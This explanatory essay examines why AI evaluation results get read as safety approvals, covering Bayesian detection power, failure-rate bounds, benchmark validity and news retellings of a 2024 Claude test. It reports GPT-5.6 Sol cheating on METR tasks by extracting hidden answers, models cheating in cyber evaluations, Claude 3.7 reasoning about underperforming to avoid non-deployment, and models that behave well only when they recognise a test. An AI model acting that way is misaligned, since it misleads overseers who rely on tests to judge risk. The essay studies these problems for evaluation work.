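# How AI test results that certify nothing come to be treated as approval

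## What AI evaluators report and what they decline to say

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. Developers test their own models, and outside companies, nonprofits and government institutes test them too, often in the weeks before public release. Many evaluators attach a disclaimer saying that the published result does not show that the system is safe and is not an approval. Developers, buyers, journalists and governments often treat such results as approvals anyway. This matters for AI governance because a test result is often the only outside evidence the public gets about the most capable models.

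### A disclaimer, clause by clause

In November 2024, the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) published a technical report that opens with an unusually complete disclaimer. The report covers their tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, before its release on October 22, 2024. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

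The institutes begin their disclaimer by saying that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether the system is "safe or appropriate for release", which is the conclusion most readers would want to draw. Read strictly, the disclaimer also implies that a worrying score would not have meant that Anthropic ought to hold the model back.

The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and they tried to break its safeguards. They call this a narrow set of domains and say that judging how likely or how large a risk is requires considering a range of factors they did not examine. The public sees only part of the work even within those domains, because UK AISI withheld its biology findings.

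They also call the findings preliminary because of how they ran the tests. Staff had the model for a limited period, and they expected real users, with more time, to get more out of it and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. They also spent much less on the model's attempts than a person doing the same tasks would have cost, so the scores may understate its abilities. One biology result shows how much the test setup can affect scores. US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the model fell well short of human experts without software tools but beat them when it had tools.

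The institutes note briefly that they assessed a pre-release version and that an updated one may give different findings. Elsewhere in the report, they equate the tested model with the dated version that Anthropic offered to customers, so readers can't quite tell whether the two versions differed, or by how much.

The remaining clauses concern endorsement. The institutes compared the new model with an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, but they had tuned their test software mainly to the two Claude models. Safety testers worry most about underestimating a new model's dangerous skills, and the tuning guards against that. It also makes the comparison a poor guide for buyers. The institutes state that they are not endorsing any system's capabilities or its suitability for any task. A last sentence adds that naming a commercial product does not mean recommending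 it. NIST, the American standards agency that then housed US AISI, includes a similar sentence in many of its reports on laboratory work.

### The tests and the people who run them

LAB-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat. RealityTest (June 2026), a more recent benchmark listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. UK AISI's October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because they do not mirror how people use a model.

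In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as breaking into a computer system to find hidden text. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what models can do on their own, ran software tasks of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually summarizes its results as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol's cheating made this figure hard to compute. METR detected more of it than in any public model it had run on the same test software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted cheating as success, the time horizon was more than 270 hours. When it excluded those attempts,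 the time horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. This tests a system in more depth than a benchmark but covers less, and UK AISI notes that its experts usually try each scenario only once. In July 2026 the institute described how one of its red teams attacks the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. Human studies take even longer. They compare people who have an AI system with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search, which comes closest to measuring what the system changes in practice. In February 2026 UK AISI reported a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit that measured how much AI models raise workers' productivity on common tasks.

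Who runs the test affects what the evaluator can see and what it is free to publish. OpenAI tests its own models and reports on them in system cards, which developers use to describe tests and safeguards at release. Irregular, a security company, worked with UK AISI in early 2026 on how test budgets affect success in cyber tasks. Governments also run tests, and in July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. METR's page for *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports since March 2023, twelve of them done in partnership with the developer. METR, the best-known nonprofit in the field, accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

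### Measuring, judging, certifying, endorsing

METR's report on Sol contains a measurement, the time horizon, and an opinion. METR believes that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and that it stays below the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. METR hardly used the time horizon to form this opinion, relying instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Someone who hears only that METR tested Sol and found it below the "Critical" level will naturally assume that the test produced the finding.

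An evaluator may disagree with the developer. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), in its original review, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so a headline could accurately report either judgment alone.

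An endorsement is a recommendation or approval, whether or not it rests on any standard. People can appear to endorse a product merely by taking part in a test of it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, reports that the company engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. In the acknowledgements, just before the testers' names, OpenAI states that participation "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. In a footnote, the company adds that it was looking for clearer terms than "red team", partly to avoid "false assurances".

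Certification has the most exact definition, which comes from ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard vocabulary for checking products against requirements. In that standard, testing means following a procedure to determine one or more characteristics of an object, without having to decide whether they are good enough. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the object demonstrably fulfils specified requirements. (Auditors use the word more narrowly, for a signed statement that specified claims held within a stated scope and period.) Certification is attestation by a third party, who is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. Attestation by the maker is called a "declaration".

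OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes close to a declaration in this sense. OpenAI assesses its three new models under its Preparedness Framework. It treats all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, finds that none reaches "High" in AI self-improvement, and states that it has put safeguards in place to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The card therefore has requirements, thresholds and a decision, but OpenAI supplied all of them.

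In most outside evaluations, the tester is at least partly independent, but the largest obstacle to certification is that there is no standard to certify against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. She argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Without a standard there is also no pass mark, so a time horizon of 11.3 hours is neither a pass nor a fail until someone sets the number that a model must not exceed. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it had a longer-term ambition to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold.

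Certification also needs someone to make the decision and answer for it. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet case, the institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release, but Anthropic decided whether to release the model. A statement of conformity also has to remain valid, and ISO/IEC 17000 calls the repeated checks that maintain it "surveillance". In 2024 the two institutes planned more extensive tests after release, as far as their agreements with the companies allowed, but these were planned as research, and no certification would lapse if they did not happen.

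### Why they decline to certify

The earliest official explanation for not certifying systems is partly about mandate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, says that the institute is not a regulator, that its evaluations will not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The paper also gives a technical reason: evaluations may not fully reveal the limits of a model's capabilities or give assurance that its safeguards work. A year later, in *Early lessons*, UK AISI put the technical reason first. Its "sense" was that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

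Better science could remove the technical reason, but it would not give responsibility for release to a body that lacks it. So far, the technical reason remains. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and around the same time it showed that raising the usual cap on computing power changes how capable an agent appears.

METR's explanation has more to do with access and independence. Its staff began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which OpenAI invited to test whether early versions of GPT-4 could replicate and gather resources without human help. According to the system card, the model was "probably not yet capable" of this, and the team could not fine-tune it and never had the final version. In a later post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR acknowledged "some confusion" and asked people not to think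 of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Those exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and no one had formally expected the results to inform the decision to deploy.

METR still states the limits of its evaluations, now in more detail. In its June 2026 report on Sol, it warns readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on METR to provide. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it works this way because evaluators can try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.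 In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their METR review "relatively lightweight" and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It begins by disclosing that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, so readers have to take much of the basis for those conclusions on trust.

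These evaluators hope their evidence will influence decisions, but they decline to vouch for the decisions themselves. According to the British founding paper, evaluations would make decisions by governments and companies better informed. UK AISI has called evaluations a key tool for deciding whether a system's safeguards are sufficient, and it counts public confidence among the benefits of independent testing. When OpenAI detected overt misbehaviour in Sol and reported it to METR, METR considered this "a reassuring sign" about the company's ability to catch something worse. The evaluators' position is consistent, and they have stated it plainly for years, yet their results are still treated as approval.

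## How far a clean test result should change a judgement of safety

A clean test result, meaning that the test found no serious problem, is usually some evidence of safety, but people who treat it as approval give it too much weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows exactly how much a clean result should change a judgement of safety once someone supplies the inputs.

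### Bayes' rule and detection power

Suppose an evaluator tests a model for one serious flaw, such as a willingness to help users break into computer systems. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the flaw. Let d be the test's detection power, the probability that the test finds the flaw if the model has it. Assume for now that the test raises no false alarms. A clean result can then come about in two ways: the model has the flaw and the test misses it, with probability p(1 − d), or the model does not have it, with probability 1 − p. After a clean result, the probability of a flaw is therefore

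p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Someone who starts at 20% should end at about 18% if d is 0.1, at 11% if d is 0.5, and at 2.4% if d is 0.9.

| Detection power | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |

The evaluator could truthfully publish "the test found no serious problem" for every row of this table. A clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − d, whatever those odds were before. Two readers who disagree about how risky the model was to begin with should therefore change their odds by the same factor if they agree on d, which reports rarely estimate.

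Detection power depends on the flaw as well as the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would complete a benchmark without giving any. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred would almost never pass all of them, so d is about 0.995. At one in a thousand, the model would pass 59% of the time, and d falls to about 0.4. At one in ten thousand, it would pass 95% of the time, and d is about 0.05. A clean result therefore nearly rules out a common flaw but is very weak evidence against a rare one, and the worst harms may well be rare.

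If a test also flags sound models, with probability f, a clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − f). Kaur uses this to argue that a high attack success rate is weak evidence that a red team is good. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 3%. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the estimate should fall only to about 14%, because the team breaks nearly every model it tests.

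Several clean results are better evidence of safety than one, but how much better depends on why each test might miss a flaw. If two tests each have a 50% chance of catching a flaw (d = 0.5) and their misses are unrelated, two clean results lower the probability of a flaw from 20% to about 6%. If both tests would miss the flaw for the same reason, for instance because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the second result adds nothing and the probability stays at 11%, where the first result left it.

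### No failures in 300 trials

Many evaluations report a count, such as no harmful answers to 300 prompts. If n independent trials produce no failures, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is r, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%.

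A clean run of 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, which may sound small. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the failure rate times the number of uses. At 1%, ten million uses would be expected to produce 100,000 failures. Lowering the upper limit to one expected failure would take about 30 million clean trials. But the limit is high because the test was short, and the true rate may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a work on drug safety, notes that the rule behind such limits can suggest higher frequencies for unobserved side effects than they really have.

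Medical researchers have used the rule of three for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise clinical studies, advises that when a trial reports no adverse events, reviewers should ask how thorough the methods for detecting them were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If an automated grader catches half of a model's harmful answers, a clean run of 300 answers puts an upper bound of 1% on the rate of harmful answers that the grader notices, but the bound on the actual rate is 2%.

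The rule also assumes independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in families, with many rewordings of one request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur estimates that the effective number of prompts is roughly 29% of the nominal number. Three hundred prompts then count as fewer than ninety independent ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 1% to more than 3%.

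Attackers who adapt break the assumption more thoroughly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial, and on Kaur's account a second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed. After release, ordinary users stumble on failures at a roughly fixed rate, but an attacker searches for a failure, repeats whatever works and can pass it on. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used software to refine attack prompts, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A failure rate from fixed prompts is a poor guide to what such an attacker would achieve, so multiplying it by ten million uses could greatly underestimate the number of failures.

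*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that nobody has thought of by adapting a problem from ecology: after recording many animals, how likely is it that the next one belongs to a species not yet on the list? The method treats kinds of failure as species. After every trial, it updates an upper bound on the probability that the next use will produce a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often developers check it, so they can stop testing once it is low enough. On a set of real coding sessions, the new method gave tighter bounds than the simple classical one.

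In its basic form, the method needs test inputs drawn at random from those the system will receive after release. Li and colleagues extend it to cases where the two differ, but testers still have to know how they differ, which is hard to predict for future attackers. The bound covers how often new failures occur but not how bad they are. Yet the paper describes its main goal as a procedure that "certifies when the system is safe to release", which treats a bound on a probability as a verdict on safety.

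### What lowers detection power for AI

A test can miss a dangerous ability if the evaluator does not draw it out, a process called elicitation. This can involve trying better prompts, giving the model tools, training it further or getting round its safeguards. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated actor could get from a model. Published research often leaves out the details readers need to spot this problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. Only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, reported whether that reasoning was switched on. The median paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. A finding that AI cannot do something may therefore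 come from testing a weaker model, or from settings that limited what it could do.

Short access to a model has a similar effect. In 2024 UK AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing. It starts with quick automated tests that take a few days, and concerning or surprising findings trigger slower tests, up to several weeks of expert work. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but the experts never see a flaw that the quick tests miss. If the quick tests catch half of all flaws and the experts catch 90% of those they see, the scheme catches 45%. The institute listed false negatives in the lower tiers as an open question.

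The rule of three is too crude for a red-team scenario that experts try only once. The exact calculation shows that, at the same 95% confidence, one clean attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Expert red-teaming can still have high detection power, because an expert's attempt probes much more thoroughly than a benchmark prompt. But that power comes from the expert's skill, and readers can't judge it from the report of a clean attempt.

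Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem, because running more of the same tests does not help. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that is equally likely to be sound or misaligned, where a misaligned assistant prefers to write insecure code once in use. If a misaligned assistant misbehaves on a random 1% of tasks, a thousand clean tests reduce the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can tell tests from real use and misbehaves only in real use, it passes all thousand tests, as a sound assistant would, and the odds stay even.

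Current models are somewhere between these cases. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. Its written reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers to stay below the 50% threshold. It ultimately submitted correct answers, but it had first noted that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour.

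METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol did not produce a usable time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Counting these attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the tasks honestly too. Counting them as successes treats the ability to find a loophole as the ability to do the work, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If a regulator had set a limit of 100 hours, Sol would have passed with cheating counted as failure and failed with cheating counted as success.

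METR had better access than many evaluators, including to Sol's raw reasoning and to a version METR calls "railfree". It observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected Sol's misbehaviour, but says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In Bayesian terms, a cleaner record can come from a better model or from a fall in d, and an observer cannot tell which from the record alone. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot settle the question, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

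Evaluators can estimate detection power for some flaws. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which evaluators run the whole procedure several times on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and count how often they find it. She writes that laboratories often build such models, but almost none report the resulting rate. If the new model recognises tests and the reference model does not, the control will overstate d. Even so, a reader who knew that a red team had found a planted ability in nine runs out of ten could use 0.9 as an estimate of d in Bayes' rule.

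### Whether a score measures safety at all

A benchmark score can also mislead because the benchmark measures something other than the flaw it is meant to detect. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. A quiz about ethics has good construct validity as a measure of moral knowledge but may have very little as a measure of how a model will behave.

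In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example from alignment benchmarks. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers reading the same paper sometimes disagreed, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the shortfalls are too large for this to matter much.

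The earlier paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks simply reward more capable models. It combined each of 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. On a scale where 100% means the same order, the result was 82% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A developer could improve on both by training a bigger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. But three tests of bias correlated only weakly with capability, and more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

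A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability may still be useful, because more capable models may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, and someone choosing a model would want to know that. But a rising score on it is weak evidence of any special effort on safety. Ren and colleagues also found a case of the misreading that concerns evaluators. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes one set of questions as a comparison, and Google DeepMind reported performance on that set as a safety metric even though it closely follows general capability. Ren and colleagues remark that little or nothing reinforces the norms benchmark authors state for using their benchmarks.

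The models in that study are now old, and later work has moved from single correlations to fuller methods. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a statistical model to check whether tests of the same ability agree with each other and whether they separate that ability from others. The benchmarks have not improved much. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that their designers had defined in advance. Only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. About 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, so the others could count a rude joke and a working recipe for a poison as one failure each.

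### "Negative predictive power"

Some benchmark makers warn that a good score does not prove a system is safe. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released a trial version of its safety benchmark in 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) states that the benchmark "only has negative predictive power", meaning that a bad score reveals a weakness but a good score shows only that the testers didn't find one. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), which presents a set of 100 blatantly dangerous prompts, had already applied the phrase even to a model that gives no unsafe answers.

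The wording is unfortunate because a doctor would take it to mean nearly the opposite of what MLCommons intends. In medicine, a test's negative predictive value is the probability that a patient with a clean result is healthy, so strong negative predictive power would make a clean result reassuring. The statement also goes too far if taken literally. A clean result would carry no information only if d were zero (or no higher than the rate of false alarms), and 43,090 prompts will catch some unsafe models, even if the prompts are simple and cover only seven of the thirteen hazard categories MLCommons had identified. The statement makes more sense as a practical warning, because a reader who does not know d cannot tell how much reassurance the score provides.

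Vidgen and colleagues write that users "could easily misinterpret" a good result, and they promised clear guidance. They hid the names of the models they had tested and graded them from low to high risk. They had considered using stars, letter grades or metals, but worried that people would be more likely to misread those. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of the same effort and started from a list of problems in the trial version of the benchmark that could give people a false sense of safety.

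The full version, AILuminate, is more ambiguous. Ghosh and colleagues state that no evaluation system can guarantee safety. They also disclose that the benchmark covers only exchanges of one prompt and one response, and that the margin of error on a result can span more than one grade. But the grades now run from "Poor" to "Excellent", and the paper lists informed decisions about "deployment readiness" among the benchmark's uses. To a buyer, "Excellent" next to a product's name looks very much like an endorsement.

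### When relying on a clean result is reasonable

People should still take clean results into account. Ignoring one assumes that d is zero, which is usually false. A competent team that spends two weeks attacking a model will find some of its flaws. It is therefore a mistake to assign the same 20% probability to a model that survived this testing as to one that nobody tested, just as it is a mistake to drop the probability to zero. If the two models are otherwise alike, the tested one is the better choice.

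For common harms, a clean result can be strong evidence. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts with one at half that rate. Over 520 prompts, the worse model would give about five harmful answers on average, and the better one between two and three. A test with no harmful answers cuts the odds that this is the worse model to about 7% of what they were. Even one harmful answer would favour the better model, because the worse one would be expected to give more. *Missing data as data* makes a related point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report none, burglary is at least rare there, provided that they answer truthfully, but if most residents don't respond, it could still be common.

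Results from outside testers also deserve some extra weight. Most readers cannot test a frontier model themselves, and their other source is often the company selling it. UK AISI argues that independent evaluators can choose which risks to examine without a conflict of interest, and that developers can strengthen their safeguards after hearing what the testers found. It also sees independent tests as a way to encourage developers to try harder, and that encouragement would weaken if everyone ignored good results. Readers should give these results less weight because developers have some say over which ones appear and because the tested model may differ from the released one, but the results should still count in a judgement of safety.

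The evidence needed depends on what is at stake. Kaur applies a standard rule from decision theory, under which release makes sense if the odds of a flaw are no higher than 1 to L, where L is how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Someone who starts with a 20% probability of a flaw and an L of 10 needs a clean result from a test with a d of at least 0.6. With an L of 100, the test needs a d of at least 0.96. A company that wants help drafting newsletters and a government worried about biological weapons can both reason correctly from the same clean result and reach opposite decisions. So even an evaluator who knew d exactly could not issue one verdict for every reader.

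A reader is no longer updating reasonably once their conclusion stops depending on the details of the test. A reader who is updating would be less reassured by 30 clean trials than by 3,000, would not count a clean cybersecurity test as evidence about biology, and would reconsider if a later team broke the model. Someone who treats the result as a certificate reacts the same way to any clean result, because all that matters to them is that a respectable body ran a test and the model passed. Actual certification lets people stop asking how much was tested and what the test covered, because a certifier has already judged the evidence. Nobody has made that judgement after a clean evaluation, so a reader who acts on the result has to make it. If a harm occurs once in ten thousand prompts, a clean run of AdvBench lets a laboratory say only that the rate is probably below one in 174, by Kaur's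 calculation.

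## How qualifications are lost as a result is repeated

Readers need to know a test's limits to judge how much its result is worth, but most people learn of the result from a summary, a company announcement or a news story, which may leave those limits out. The 2024 test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI is a useful case because the institutes' disclaimer was very thorough and because the test found weaknesses in the model's safeguards. Both institutes got past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. US AISI's attempts worked in most cases, and UK AISI's worked routinely.

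### One test and its retellings

The first retelling of the tests appeared on October 22, 2024, when Anthropic released the model, four weeks before the institutes published their report and its disclaimer on November 19. Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), mentions in one sentence that the two institutes had jointly tested the model before release. In the next sentence, Anthropic adds that it also evaluated the model for catastrophic risks and found that its "ASL-2 Standard" remained appropriate. (ASL-2 is a level in Anthropic's own safety policy, for models that do not need the stricter safeguards of ASL-3.) The announcement does not mention what the institutes found, although they had already shared their initial findings with Anthropic.

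Journalists then rewrote those two sentences. The Stack, a technology news site, reported only that the testing had taken place, and attributed this to the company. The Digital Insider's *Anthropic unveils new Claude AI models and ‘computer control’* reported that the developments had "undergone rigorous safety evaluations", and mentioned the institutes' testing in the same sentence. The word "rigorous" does not appear in the announcement. The story also applied the ASL-2 finding to "these models", although Anthropic's sentence and the institutes' tests were only about Sonnet.

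On November 7, Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) merged the two sentences into a claim that Anthropic had worked with the institutes on testing "to ensure Claude 3.5 Sonnet adheres to ASL-2 safety standards". This made it seem that two government bodies had helped check the model against Anthropic's own policy. The writer could not have consulted the disclaimer, which the institutes published twelve days later.

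The institutes dropped some qualifications themselves. Alongside the technical report, they published a shorter web page, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. There they still call the findings preliminary, mention the limited time and resources, and warn that small differences between models may fall within the margin of error. They also write that the safeguard results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks". But they leave out both the statement about whether the model is safe or appropriate for release and the refusal to endorse it.

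The warning about comparing models is also weaker on the web page than in the technical report. The technical report states that the comparison "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". On the web page, the comparisons are "intended only to assess the relative capability improvements" of the new model, which suggests that they can do so. Each of the four key findings on cybersecurity and software compares Claude's score with the best score of the other models. On US AISI's 40 cybersecurity challenges, those scores were 32.5% and 35%, a difference of one challenge.

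Some later writers mentioned a limitation of the tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), a same-day news summary, noted that the biology results came only from the American side. The Center for AI Policy, which argued for more oversight of frontier models, mentioned the limited time and resources. But it also compared the model to a product "failing key safety tests", which in other industries would lead to a recall. The institutes had set no pass mark, so their disclaimer rules out treating the results as a failure as firmly as it rules out treating them as approval.

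Raconteur, a business publication, later wrote that Claude "far outperformed other models in biological research". The institutes' web page says it performed comparably to the other models on the biology questions. The error may have come from the DNA and protein questions, where Claude with software tools beat both the other models and the human experts. Raconteur also called UK AISI a "standards body". But it warned buyers that safety is not guaranteed, and it reported the view that tests without standard methods cannot be a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe. These caveats are closer to the original disclaimer than anything on the institutes' own web page.

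| Text | Gives no verdict on release | Mentions limited time or resources | Declines to endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report, US AISI and UK AISI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web page, US AISI and UK AISI | In part, for safeguards | Yes | No |
| Announcement, Anthropic | No | No | No |
| The Digital Insider | No | No | No |
| Campus Technology | No | No | No |
| Center for AI Policy | No | Yes | No |
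| Raconteur | In part, as some people's view | No | No |

These few examples show how qualifications can disappear, but they are not a representative sample and can't show how often this happens. Errors of this kind also end up in reference works. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, lists the institutes' work under "external red-teaming or comparable auditing". METR had asked people not to use the word "audit" for its own early tests.

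### What readers infer from a tester's name

Campus Technology's version was wrong, but a careful reader could have inferred it from Anthropic's two accurate sentences. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without stating it. In his best-known example, a professor recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because a professor who had anything better to say would have said it.

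The inference depends on assuming that writers include only what is relevant. Someone reading Anthropic's announcement may wonder why the company mentions the institutes just before its safety conclusion. The obvious explanation is that their tests support the conclusion. The reader may also think that a company would be unlikely to name testers who disagreed. The reader then believes that two governments consider ASL-2 appropriate for the model, which neither Anthropic nor the institutes stated.

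A writer can cancel an implicature without contradiction. Anthropic could have added that the institutes took no position on its conclusion, and both of its sentences would still have been true. The institutes' disclaimer did roughly this, but in a different document four weeks later. In Anthropic's defence, the word "also" suggests two separate exercises, and a company that discloses outside testing cannot prevent every inference. Submitting a model to outside testers is also some evidence that the developer is careful, but it is much weaker evidence about the model when the announcement omits what the testers found. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* uses the same arrangement and also names METR.

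Coverage from 2026 shows how a respected institute's name can help a misreading spread. UK AISI's cyber evaluations measure skills that could help someone break into computer systems, so a high score is a reason for more concern. In April, an AI-generated article, gentic.news' *Claude Mythos Preview First to Pass AISI Cyber Evaluation* (2026), presented a strong result as outside validation of the model's safeguards. It cautioned that completing the evaluation does not make a model "unhackable", but this qualifies a claim the institute had not made. AI Productivity's *AISI Tests Claude Mythos Preview for Offensive Cyber Capabilities* correctly described the same evaluation as a test of how the model could help an attacker. It then called UK AISI the body "responsible for testing frontier AI models before public release", which makes testing by agreement sound compulsory, although UK AISI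 has said since its founding that it is not a regulator.

### Exaggeration in press releases and news

Most of the measured evidence on lost qualifications comes from medicine, so it applies to AI evaluations only by analogy. The closest parallel to the Sonnet case is *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (2014). Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They looked for claims in the press releases and news stories that were stronger than those in the papers. If a paper reported that wine drinkers had more cancer, for example, they checked whether the press release or the news said that wine causes cancer.

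| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the press release did | News that exaggerated when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

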